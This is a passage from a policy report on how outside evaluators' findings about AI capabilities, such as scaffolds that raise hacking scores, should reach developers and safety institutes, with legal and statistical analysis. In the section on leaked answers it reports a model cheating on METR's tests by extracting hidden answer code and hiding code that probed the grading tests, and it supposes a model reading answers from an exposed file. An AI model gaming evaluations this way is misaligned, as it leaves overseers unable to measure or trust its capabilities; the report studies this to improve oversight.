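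The exception could apply to nearly all of the most serious capability findings. Measure 3.5 allows a longer delay, with no maximum, if publication would materially increase a large-scale risk. A developer could argue this about almost any method that makes a model better at hacking, though an evaluator could weaken the argument by leaving the scaffold out of the publication.

The code treats findings from before release differently. Signatories must include any available reports from their outside evaluators in the safety report they send to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and must let the evaluators control publication. They must also describe the evaluators' access and resources, or arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. This direct route covers only the test conditions, but it is still useful because the office can give less weight to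 a reassuring result from an evaluator that had only two days and a small token budget.

The code also lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk. One is that a company does not retaliate against anyone who learns of large-scale risks while working for it and gives the authorities well-founded information about them. That wording seems broad enough to include a contracted evaluator, but it is an example of good practice and not a separate guarantee.

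The AI Office has also been considering who should count as an independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July 2026, on the qualifications and independence that evaluation organisations should have.

### What an audit law would have to say

A law that requires audits does not necessarily require auditors to report what they find to the government. To oblige an auditor to report a capability finding to anyone but its client, a law would need to do four things:

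- cover what a model can do, and not only whether the developer followed its own procedures
- name a recipient other than the client
- set a deadline
- override any confidentiality agreement that forbids the report

Two US state measures, Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405, may meet these conditions, but their current texts need to be checked. AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors. A register would help a safety institute identify auditors, but would not by itself require them to report anything to the institute.

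The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". It adds that evaluators have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This could happen if a company advertised that it had passed an audit while the auditor's most worrying result stayed confidential.

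### What clinical investigators and financial auditors must report

In a drug trial, the company that sponsors the trial relies on doctors, called investigators, to give the drug to patients. Under US rules, an investigator must immediately report a serious adverse event to the sponsor, whether or not the drug seems to be the cause. The report must include the investigator's view on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. (Events that the trial is designed to measure, such as deaths in a trial of survival, mostly follow separate rules.)

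The sponsor must then tell FDA and all the other investigators about any suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected, within 15 days of deciding that it qualifies. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must tell FDA within 7 days. Investigators must also tell the ethics board that oversees the trial about unexpected problems that put patients at risk.

Evaluators could easily adopt the investigator's rule and report every result above an agreed size to the developer at once, without first deciding whether it matters. The developer would then have to tell the safety institute and the model's other evaluators, who could try the scaffold on their own tests. If the developer had no such duty, the report might never reach them.

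US law anticipates this problem in financial auditing. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act covers an auditor who discovers that a public company has probably broken the law. The process has several steps:

1. The auditor tells the company's management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
2. If the violation is material, the company fails to deal with it properly, and the failure is serious enough to affect the audit report or make the auditor resign, the auditor reports to the full board.
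3. The board has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one further business day, even if it resigns.

No private lawsuit against the auditor over the findings in that report can succeed. The company has a chance to act first, but it cannot keep the regulator from finding out by ignoring the auditor.

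An auditor that depends on a client can avoid this duty to report by not investigating. Congress created the duty in 1995, years before the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees, and it ignored signs of fraud, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). An AI evaluator can likewise avoid findings it would have to report if it stops improving the scaffold it uses to test a model. A reporting duty therefore works better if somebody other than the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, or if a safety institute repeats some of the tests.

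### Whether evaluators should report directly to a safety institute

The main argument for requiring evaluators to report directly to a safety institute is that the institute would get earlier warning. It would not have to wait for the developer to pass on a finding, which the developer might delay because it is preparing a launch or hopes the result is a mistake. The institute could also compare findings from several evaluators and test whether a scaffold improves other companies' models too.

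The main argument against it is that developers control access. If every embarrassing result went straight to a government, some developers would hire fewer evaluators or give them less capable versions of a model. Let N be the number of material findings that evaluators make in a year, q the share that developers already pass on to the institute, and d the share that would disappear because developers narrowed access. The institute would receive

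qN findings without a direct duty, and (1 − d)N with one

so it would learn more only if d < 1 − q. Suppose evaluators make 20 material findings a year and developers pass on 12 of them. If narrower access cost 4 findings, the institute would receive 16 instead of 12, although nobody would learn of the other 4. If it cost 10, the institute would receive only 10. Neither q nor d is known, and d would be much smaller in a country whose law guaranteed evaluators access.

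A duty to report directly to the government could also damage trust between evaluators and a developer's staff. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have candid, one-to-one conversations with employees. Engineers may say less to someone who has to pass on their comments to the government. A law could reduce this problem by limiting the duty to test results.

Evaluators risk being sued whether or not they report. A developer could sue an evaluator whose false alarm delayed a launch, and a victim of an attack could sue one who failed to warn of the danger. At a 2024 workshop, the researcher Deb Raji listed a lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers that AI auditors face, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024). Any rule that requires reporting should therefore protect evaluators who report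 in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

The institute must also be able to use the reports it receives. Adan and colleagues examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute contributed translations and, later, test tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. An institute that cannot run the model can warn defenders but cannot confirm the finding. A law could let it pass the report to an institute that can run the model.

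The best compromise is the procedure used for financial auditors. An evaluator with a material finding about a released model would tell the developer. The developer would then have five business days to inform the safety institute and send the evaluator a copy of its notice. If no copy arrived by then, the evaluator would report the finding to the institute on the next business day. Developers could present the finding first, with their own explanation, so they would have less reason to restrict evaluators' access than if evaluators had to report directly to the institute immediately.

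For an unreleased model, the developer could instead have until launch to tell the institute about the finding, and could use the time to add safeguards or revise its safety case. If the developer was already using the model widely inside the company, a deadline of five business days would be safer, because a model can cause harm through internal use alone.

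## What regulators and safety institutes can require, receive and pass on

A duty to report capability findings achieves little if developers never hear of those findings. The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring developers to look for outside results about their released models. California's law, and probably New York's, requires a report only after an incident. Safety institutes can search for outside results and run tests themselves, and six large companies have a private agreement to warn one another about dangerous capabilities.

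### What the EU code requires developers to look for

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the voluntary code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. SpaceXAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most advanced models. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the list. They are four of the five companies for which the Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation methods. The code therefore does not bind some of the developers that disclose least about their tests. Developers that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

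Measure 3.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to gather "model-independent information" about each large-scale risk. Its eight example methods include web searches, literature reviews, expert interviews and studies of what other companies' models can do. The glossary limits the term to information that is not tied to a specific model. A paper about a scaffold that helps many models would count, but one showing that Heron 2, the invented model from earlier, solves 47% of the hacking exercises arguably would not. Measure 3.1 is part of the full risk assessment, which a signatory carries out before release and whenever it has to update its report to the EU's AI Office, so it does not require a continuous search.

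After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to gather information about its capabilities until they withdraw it from the market, and to use that information to judge whether the risk is still acceptable. The measure lists eleven example methods. Signatories must take these into account but do not have to adopt all of them. Most of the methods are better at revealing how people use a model, or what harm it does, than what it can do.

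| Example method in Measure 3.5 | Could it catch an outsider's higher score? |
|---|---|
| Feedback from users | Sometimes, if the form has room to describe a method |
| Reporting channels, including anonymous ones | Yes |
| Incident reporting forms | No, unless the incident reveals a new ability |
| Bug bounties | Only if the rules admit capability findings |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Yes |
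| Regular talks with affected groups | Unlikely |
| Monitoring code repositories, malware, forums and social media for patterns of use | Often, if staff also record new scaffolds and scores |
| Supporting outside research on the model | Yes, sometimes before publication |
| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs | Rarely |
| Collecting information on breaches of the model's use restrictions | Only if the misuse reveals a new ability |
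| Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | Rarely |

The list does not include reading research papers about the developer's own model. Measure 9.1 mentions research papers, but as a source of information about serious incidents. A developer could follow many of the examples and still miss a preprint like Palisade's, which didn't describe an incident or claim a leaderboard position.

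A signatory probably cannot ignore the literature altogether. Its monitoring must be "appropriate", and the code requires everyone to interpret the measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk. The AI Office could reasonably object if a developer never searched for papers about its own model. A twelfth example, covering papers, preprints and company blogs that report what the model can do, would remove the doubt.

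### When a finding obliges a developer to update its report

Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, it must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition has occurred that the developer had listed in advance as one that would invalidate its explanation.
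- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to resources have changed materially, or will do so, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
- People's use of the model, or the products built on it, have changed materially, or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments materially undermine the real-world validity of the tests, materially improve the best evaluation methods, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

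The university group's result fits the last example best, because the developer's assessment is inaccurate whether or not the model has changed. The mention of tools and inference compute, neither of which alters the weights, weakens any argument that the model's capabilities are unchanged because its weights are. The surest trigger is a condition listed in advance. If the developer had listed "anyone reaches 40% on the hacking exercises by any method", there would be little to dispute. The code requires a list of conditions but not numerical ones, so the AI Office should ask for numbers.

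An update requires the signatory to repeat the full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate. Its tests must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, match what relevant attackers could do, and reflect the scaffolds and tools that people are expected to use with the model. A scaffold that becomes public therefore raises the standard for the developer's next round of tests. A developer that only reran its old prompt would struggle to show that it had complied.

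The deadline is vague. A signatory should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it, then give the AI Office access within five business days of approving it. The code suggests most evaluations need at least 20 business days. If the developer learned of the finding on Monday 1 June 2026, took 20 business days to test the model and approved the update at once, the AI Office might not see it until 6 July. With the AI Office's agreement, a developer can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report without delay. A drug company would have had to report an equally serious unexpected finding by 16 June, before it knew the cause.

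Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has prompted a change. A developer that searched the literature only for these updates would learn of a published finding about three months late on average. Developers can skip the regular update if they will release a more capable model within a month, if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the model's capabilities have not changed since the last report. A developer that assumes capabilities can't change while the weights stay fixed could use the last exemption to skip the review that would have corrected this assumption.

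Besides receiving the reports through its AI Office, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls under powers that were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Incident laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

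- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

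A model that solves more hacking exercises in a new scaffold meets none of these definitions, because it has neither harmed anyone nor deceived its developer. The Legislature's stated aim was broader than its definition, since its findings describe incident reports as a way for the government to respond if models develop advanced capabilities that threaten the public. Members of the public may also report incidents, but the office does not have to review what they send.

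The law also requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and the report must include a way for people to contact the company. Someone with a finding can use that contact, although this provision does not require a reply. An outsider's scaffold does not modify the released model, so it probably does not oblige the developer to publish a new report.

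The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that kept repeating a claim after receiving a credible finding that contradicted it would have a harder time showing good faith.

The most promising provision requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they define and assess dangerous capability thresholds. If a developer committed in its framework to a new assessment whenever a credible outside score exceeded a threshold, the law would require it to carry out that assessment. But developers have little reason to make this commitment voluntarily, so it would become common only if the Legislature required it.

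New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment brings the act closer to California's, and it probably has the same gap. According to IRMI, an insurance research organisation, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Someone with only a benchmark score would have no incident to report. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that incidents must be reported within 72 hours and that the final act does not require outside audits, which might have revealed some findings.

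### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent experts can warn the AI Office about a model before anything has gone wrong. The panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal conditions for posing a systemic risk, which would bring the model under stricter rules. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

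A simple majority must approve an alert, so 31 votes would be enough if all 60 members voted. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. *Article 90* allows the panel to include information it gathered on its own initiative. A member who read about a new scaffold in a preprint could therefore start the process even if neither the finder nor the developer had told the authorities.

The Commission can respond to an alert by demanding documents, testing the model or requesting safety measures, but it does not have to. If at least a third of the panel's members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, though the AI Office can refuse.

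A higher benchmark score might not justify an alert by itself. The panel would have to explain how solving 47% of a set of exercises creates a concrete risk to the EU. The conditions for systemic risk may suit some capability findings better. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but outsiders can raise capability without adding to that total. Suppose a developer trained a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and an outsider found a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On that task, the model would perform like one trained with

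5 × 4 × 10²⁴ = 2 × 10²⁵ operations

which is twice the level at which the presumption applies. The Commission can decide that a model below the line has equivalent capabilities, and an alert could give it a reason to look. One strong result on one task would be thin evidence, though, since the conditions concern the model's capabilities and impact more generally.

The overview from artificialintelligenceact.eu, published five weeks after the appointments, does not mention any alert. It also does not list alerts among the documents that the panel makes public, so outsiders might not hear of one immediately.

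### What a safety institute can do for itself

Safety institutes can test released models without waiting for a report. AISI's work on token budgets shows how much an institute can learn by repeating its own tests under better conditions. An institute could make this routine by keeping a few strong scaffolds and running each new model in them.

An institute could afford the computing, at least for hacking tests. Suppose it ran the best model from each of eight developers on 200 exercises every three months, in each of three scaffolds. That makes 8 × 3 × 4 = 96 passes a year, which would cost around $192,000 at the earlier estimate of about $2,000 a pass. Staff time would probably cost more, and biology tests that need laboratories would cost much more. The institute would also need the developer's help to test a version with fewer safeguards.

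An institute could also commission elicitation from the people who are best at it. A security company like XBOW could run its scaffold on the institute's private exercises without handing over the scaffold's code, which would produce a score comparable with other scores. A sensible first contract would be two to three engineer-weeks, the time METR spent tuning scaffolds for some models. The institute should pay a fixed fee and require a full log whatever the result, because if it paid only for high scores, it would learn nothing about the failed attempts.

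An institute that finds a promising technique in the literature can try it on several companies' models, whereas a developer can usually run unrestricted tests only on its own.

An institute that wants to receive reports from strangers needs to publish instructions for submitting them, as a developer does. It should also say who else will see a report and whether it will test a claim or only forward it. Without that information, a finder might reasonably assume that the developer has already told the institute.

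An institute that confirms a finding can influence developers even if it has no power to give them orders. Under Measure 2.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories identifying a model's risks must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The code gives the international network of safety institutes as an example of such a body. The information can be private or public. A confirmed result could therefore become part of a developer's next assessment even if the developer had ignored the original finder.

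### How developers warn one another

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

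The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples given are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive hacking and model autonomy. The university group's hacking result would be covered if one of the six companies learned of it, but a record score on grid puzzles would not. It is less clear whether the agreement covers a general-purpose scaffold, which is only a means of producing dangerous capabilities.

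Companies may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes. These include evaluating models, so a company could test its own model in a scaffold that a competitor had passed on, but could not use that scaffold to improve a commercial coding product. This restriction should make companies more willing to share, but it may be hard to enforce, since the engineers who test models may also advise the people who build products. Competition law is another obstacle when rivals exchange technical information, and the Forum says it designed the arrangement to comply.

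It is unclear how often the companies share capability findings. Meserole (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified in June that capabilities are among the subjects of the Forum's private channel. In February, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the information covered by the agreement. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum credits the exchange with improvements in safety and security but gives no figures.

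Outside finders are not part of the agreement, so their results enter the exchange only if a member company passes them on. SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not among the six participants either. The Forum plans to include other leading AI companies, and in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share information with governments.

The Frontier Model Forum warns against rules that would require companies to report information because they shared it with each other, since companies would share less. The concern is reasonable, although the Forum's members would also benefit from having fewer duties. A law could reduce the problem by requiring developers to report any material finding, however they learned of it, so a company could not avoid the duty by leaving the Forum. The law would also need a monitoring requirement like Measure 3.5, or developers could avoid the duty by not looking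 for findings.

The Forum also cautions that early deadlines produce unreliable reports if a full analysis is expected by then. The first report of a capability finding could just give the claimed score, the model and the source, and mark the result as unconfirmed.

### When one technique works on several companies' models

Some methods, like *Tycho*'s, work on models from more than one company. If such a method made models better at hacking, telling only one developer would leave the others unprepared to protect their customers or adjust their safeguards. Whoever found the method may not know which other models it improves, and testing them all could cost more than the original research.

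If 20 finders each dealt separately with eight developers, they would need 160 working relationships (20 × 8). One central body would reduce that to 28 (20 + 8). The central body can also compare results across models. If a scaffold adds 16 points to one model and 2 to another, developers will want to know why, because the reason may show which future models the scaffold will help.

Sending the scaffold to everyone creates its own risk. Suppose each organisation that holds it has a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo. The chance of a leak is 2% with one recipient. With a central body and eight developers, it is

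1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%

if the risks are independent. The central body could first tell all eight developers the task, the score and the general type of technique, and send the code only to those that agree to test it promptly. It should also set one publication date for everyone, because an early move by one company could alert attackers, as it can with software flaws.

Safety institutes could exchange this kind of information through an existing group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China, where DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are based, is not among them.

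The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has refocused on the science of evaluation. For measuring the upper limit of a model's ability, the network's guide advises evaluators to refine their prompts over successive runs and to document every change, the reason for it and its effect. These records would help one institute repeat another's result. The guide excludes tests of agents from its main scope, though it says many of its practices still apply to them. Many of the known outside findings came from agents, so the network would need a separate format for exchanging scaffolds and logs.

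### Comparing a central body with company channels

O'Brien and colleagues proposed a central government coordinator, but finders can also write to each company separately. Each arrangement has different weaknesses.

| | Central public body | Separate company channels |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slower for one model, because somebody has to sort and forward the report; faster when several companies are affected | Fast if the company answers, since it can start testing at once |
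| Trust | Finders need not rely on a company to admit a problem, but companies may fear penalties | Companies may be more candid, but finders may expect silence or a dispute |
| Secrecy | One store of many dangerous methods is an attractive target; public-records laws may apply | Fewer people see each method, but the company can also hide the finding |
| Coverage | Can include every developer and models with public weights | Only companies with a working channel and staff who read it |

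Reports to public bodies need explicit legal protection to stay confidential. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public-records law, but a capability finding alone is not such an incident, so a voluntary report of one might not be exempt. In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what signatories send the AI Office under the code. A public body that wants to receive working scaffolds should have a similar guarantee for outsiders' reports.

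Trust is harder to judge because finders and companies worry about different things. A public body would give finders somewhere else to go when a company does not answer, as SpaceXAI did not answer Barton-Cooper's report. But a company that expects to be penalized for reporting higher scores may stop looking for them. The body could reduce that fear by accepting early reports without treating them as admissions of wrongdoing, as the EU code already does for serious incidents.

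The best arrangement is for finders to send the same report to the developer and a public body at the same time. The developer can begin testing immediately, while the public body checks whether the technique affects other companies and keeps a record in case the developer does not respond. If the report contains a dangerous scaffold, the finder can send the public body only the score and a short description until someone there needs the code. Findings that pose no plausible danger, such as puzzle scores, can go to the developer alone to save the public body time.

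## Checking a finding and deciding whether to re-test the model

When a report arrives, the developer or safety institute has to work out whether it is true and whether it matters. Suppose a developer's safety case is based on a released model solving 20% of a certain kind of hacking exercise, and the developer has promised stronger safeguards at 50%. An outside group reports that it got the model to solve 23 of 50 exercises, or 46%. The developer could only log the result, run a small test, repeat the full evaluation, or restrict access while it investigates.

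### What 23 out of 50 would show

Before paying for any checks, the developer can calculate what the result would mean if it were genuine. A standard formula for the 95% interval around a success rate p measured in n attempts is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For p = 0.46 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 33% to 60%.

The whole interval is well above 20%. If the model's true success rate were 20%, a group would solve 23 or more of 50 exercises only about once in 33,000 tries. So unless something was wrong with the test, the safety case relies on a figure that is too low. The gain also uses up 26 of the 30 points of margin (87%), so it is clearly material.

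The result does not show whether the model has reached the 50% threshold, because 50% lies inside the interval. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would solve 23 or fewer about a third of the time. The developer has good reason to re-test the model.

A larger test might not settle the question either. If the model solved 46% of 200 exercises, the interval would run from 39% to 53%. The developer would need about 600 attempts to bring the upper end down to 50%, which would cost about $6,000 at $10 per attempt. Reaching 600 attempts by running the same 50 exercises 12 times each would measure performance on those 50 more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether they are typical.

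### Confirming the model version

An outside group's result counts against the safety case only if the group used the model that the safety case describes. Developers can change a model, or the software around it, without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users see but that the company does not disclose.

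In a review of how nine developers and seven hosting companies document their models, all nine developers offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a current list of which version each general name refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes tests of "gpt-5-thinking", while programmers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI does not say in the card how the two correspond. Anthropic came closest to linking its tests to a released model by naming the fixed version it tested, although some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one in the published evaluation.

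The hosting company can also affect test results. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Numerical precision can also change a model's behaviour, and Together AI publishes the precision at which it runs one open-weight model, while Groq does not publish it for the same model. Replicate has the best system because it identifies each version by a code calculated from the version's contents, so a tester who notes the code can later check that nothing has changed.

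One person did the scoring for *Silent Updates*, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The paper still contains at least one mistake, because it gives both three and four as the number of developers that document changes in behaviour. There is stronger support for the finding that no developer lets outsiders confirm a model's version, because Abraham and Bucknall looked specifically for counterexamples.

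The record of a finding should name the model's host and version and the dates of the test. A developer can check these against its logs, but a safety institute has to ask the developer which weights, instructions and filters were in use on those dates. If nobody can find out which version was tested, it is simpler to repeat the test on the version that the safety case covers.

### Leaked answers and cheating

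Solutions to popular hacking exercises are often online, so the model may have seen them in training, or an agent with a web browser may look them up. A tester can read the logs to see whether the model worked towards an answer or produced it immediately. Changing the secret text that the model has to find will expose a memorised answer, but not a memorised method. New exercises are the best check, because their solutions cannot have been in the training data.

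A model can also cheat during the test. METR (2026) found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same general-purpose scaffold.

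METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, here at a 50% success rate, depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest of the three figures puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of both. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

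All three rules for scoring attempts in which the model cheated have drawbacks. Counting them as failures underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do.

The same choice could change the decision about the 23 solved exercises. Suppose the logs show that in 8 of them, the model read the answer from a file the test software left exposed.

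| Treatment of the 8 attempts | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as success | 23 of 50 (46%) | 33% to 60% |
| Discard | 15 of 42 (36%) | 23% to 51% |
| Count as failure | 15 of 50 (30%) | 19% to 44% |

Under the strictest rule, the safety case's 20% figure might still be right, and the model is probably below the threshold. The figure is almost certainly wrong under the most lenient rule, and the model may have crossed the threshold. A developer that chose its rule after seeing these results could pick whichever one gave the conclusion it wanted, so it should choose the rule beforehand and publish all three results when they differ this much.

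The 8 attempts are also worth recording separately. A model that finds an exposed file and takes the answer from it has shown some ability to find weaknesses in a system, even if the exercise was meant to measure something else. The tester's instructions may have contributed to this behavior, since METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

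### A cheap reproduction

If the logs support the finding, the developer can try the group's scaffold on 20 new exercises for about $200 before committing to a larger test. A group that won't share its scaffold can run the exercises itself and send the logs.

The developer should decide in advance how many successes will lead to a full re-evaluation. In the table, a false alarm means the model reaches this cutoff by luck when its true success rate is still 20%. A miss means the model falls short of the cutoff when its true success rate is 46%.

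| Successes required out of 20 | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 5% |
| 7 | 9% | 11% |
| 8 | 3% | 22% |

If 100 reports reach this stage and half are genuine, lowering the cutoff from 8 to 6 would cause about 8 more unnecessary re-evaluations and catch about 9 more genuine findings. The lower cutoff is better unless an unnecessary re-evaluation does more damage than leaving a false figure in a safety case, which is rarely true for dangerous capabilities.

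The developer should require stronger evidence to restrict access to a model than to re-test it, because restricting access over a false alarm affects customers, including some who defend networks. Otherwise, it should keep the restriction narrow, for example by limiting long hacking sessions to customers whose identity it has checked.

### From the result to a decision

The EU code sets no fixed deadline for finishing a re-evaluation. The deadlines below are therefore suggestions, as is the choice of who decides.

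| Action | When it makes sense | Who decides | Suggested deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | The result fails a check or would be immaterial | Capability-testing team | 5 business days after the report |
| Light test on 20 new exercises | The logs hold up and the result would be material | Head of capability testing | Finish 10 business days after the report |
| Full re-evaluation | The light test reaches the cutoff | Company safety committee | Finish 25 business days after the light test |
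| Temporary restriction | The model may have crossed a dangerous threshold, and the light test supports the report | Senior executive, advised by the committee | 2 business days after the light test |

A full re-evaluation should use the finder's scaffold and the best other scaffolds available, since the finder may not have reached the model's limit. It should also test related dangerous capabilities, because a scaffold that helps a model attack networks might also help it find software flaws.

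Very short deadlines can make the tests worse. Anthropic (2026) records in its safety policy's change log that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because its staff were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the same 2024 review, it admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts, but it thought they were unlikely to have substantially understated the models' abilities.

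OpenAI already has an internal Safety Advisory Group that could make the third decision in the table. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reviews test results before a model's release and can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. With 23 successes out of 50, deeper research would be the sensible choice.

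OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra in stages like these. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first judged that the model might have reached its Critical level for hacking, then ran more evaluations, and on 1 September 2026 announced that the model had reached that level. Astra was still unreleased, so OpenAI could finish testing before customers had access. Customers can already use a released model, so its developer may need to restrict it temporarily while investigating.

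### Triggers set in advance

A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges a developer to test a released model again. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds because existing rules rely on terms such as "material change" without defining them:

- **Capability triggers** require a full re-evaluation. They apply when a change raises benchmark scores beyond a set limit, significantly alters how often the model refuses dangerous requests, or introduces a dangerous capability that was absent before.
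- **Drift triggers** require the developer to update its documentation. They apply when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount.
- **Component triggers** require the developer to disclose a change within a fixed period. They apply when it alters something around the model, such as its instructions, filters, tools or inference-compute budget.

If a developer raised its model's token budget tenfold, the component trigger would require disclosure even though the weights had not changed. If scores on hacking exercises then rose past the limit, the capability trigger would require a full re-evaluation.

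*Silent Updates* gives stronger evidence for the need for triggers than for how they would work. It shows that outsiders cannot reliably match a published evaluation to the model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall did not test how often the triggers would apply or how many dangerous changes they would catch, and they do not specify the limits. They also warn that companies might optimise their models for the benchmarks in the triggers while the models' other behaviour changes. Changing the benchmarks regularly, or keeping some of them private, would reduce this risk.

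All three triggers depend on a change to the deployed system. An outsider who builds a better scaffold has not changed that system, so the 46% result might not activate any of the triggers. Developers should therefore add a trigger for new evidence, such as "a light test within 10 business days of any credible report that would use a quarter of the margin".

### When many weak reports add up

A developer can investigate a strong report immediately, whereas drug regulators often must wait for more reports. But some reports are too weak to justify a test on their own, especially when the test requires a biology laboratory rather than $200 of computing. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting reports about an AI system over time and acting when the combined evidence is strong enough.

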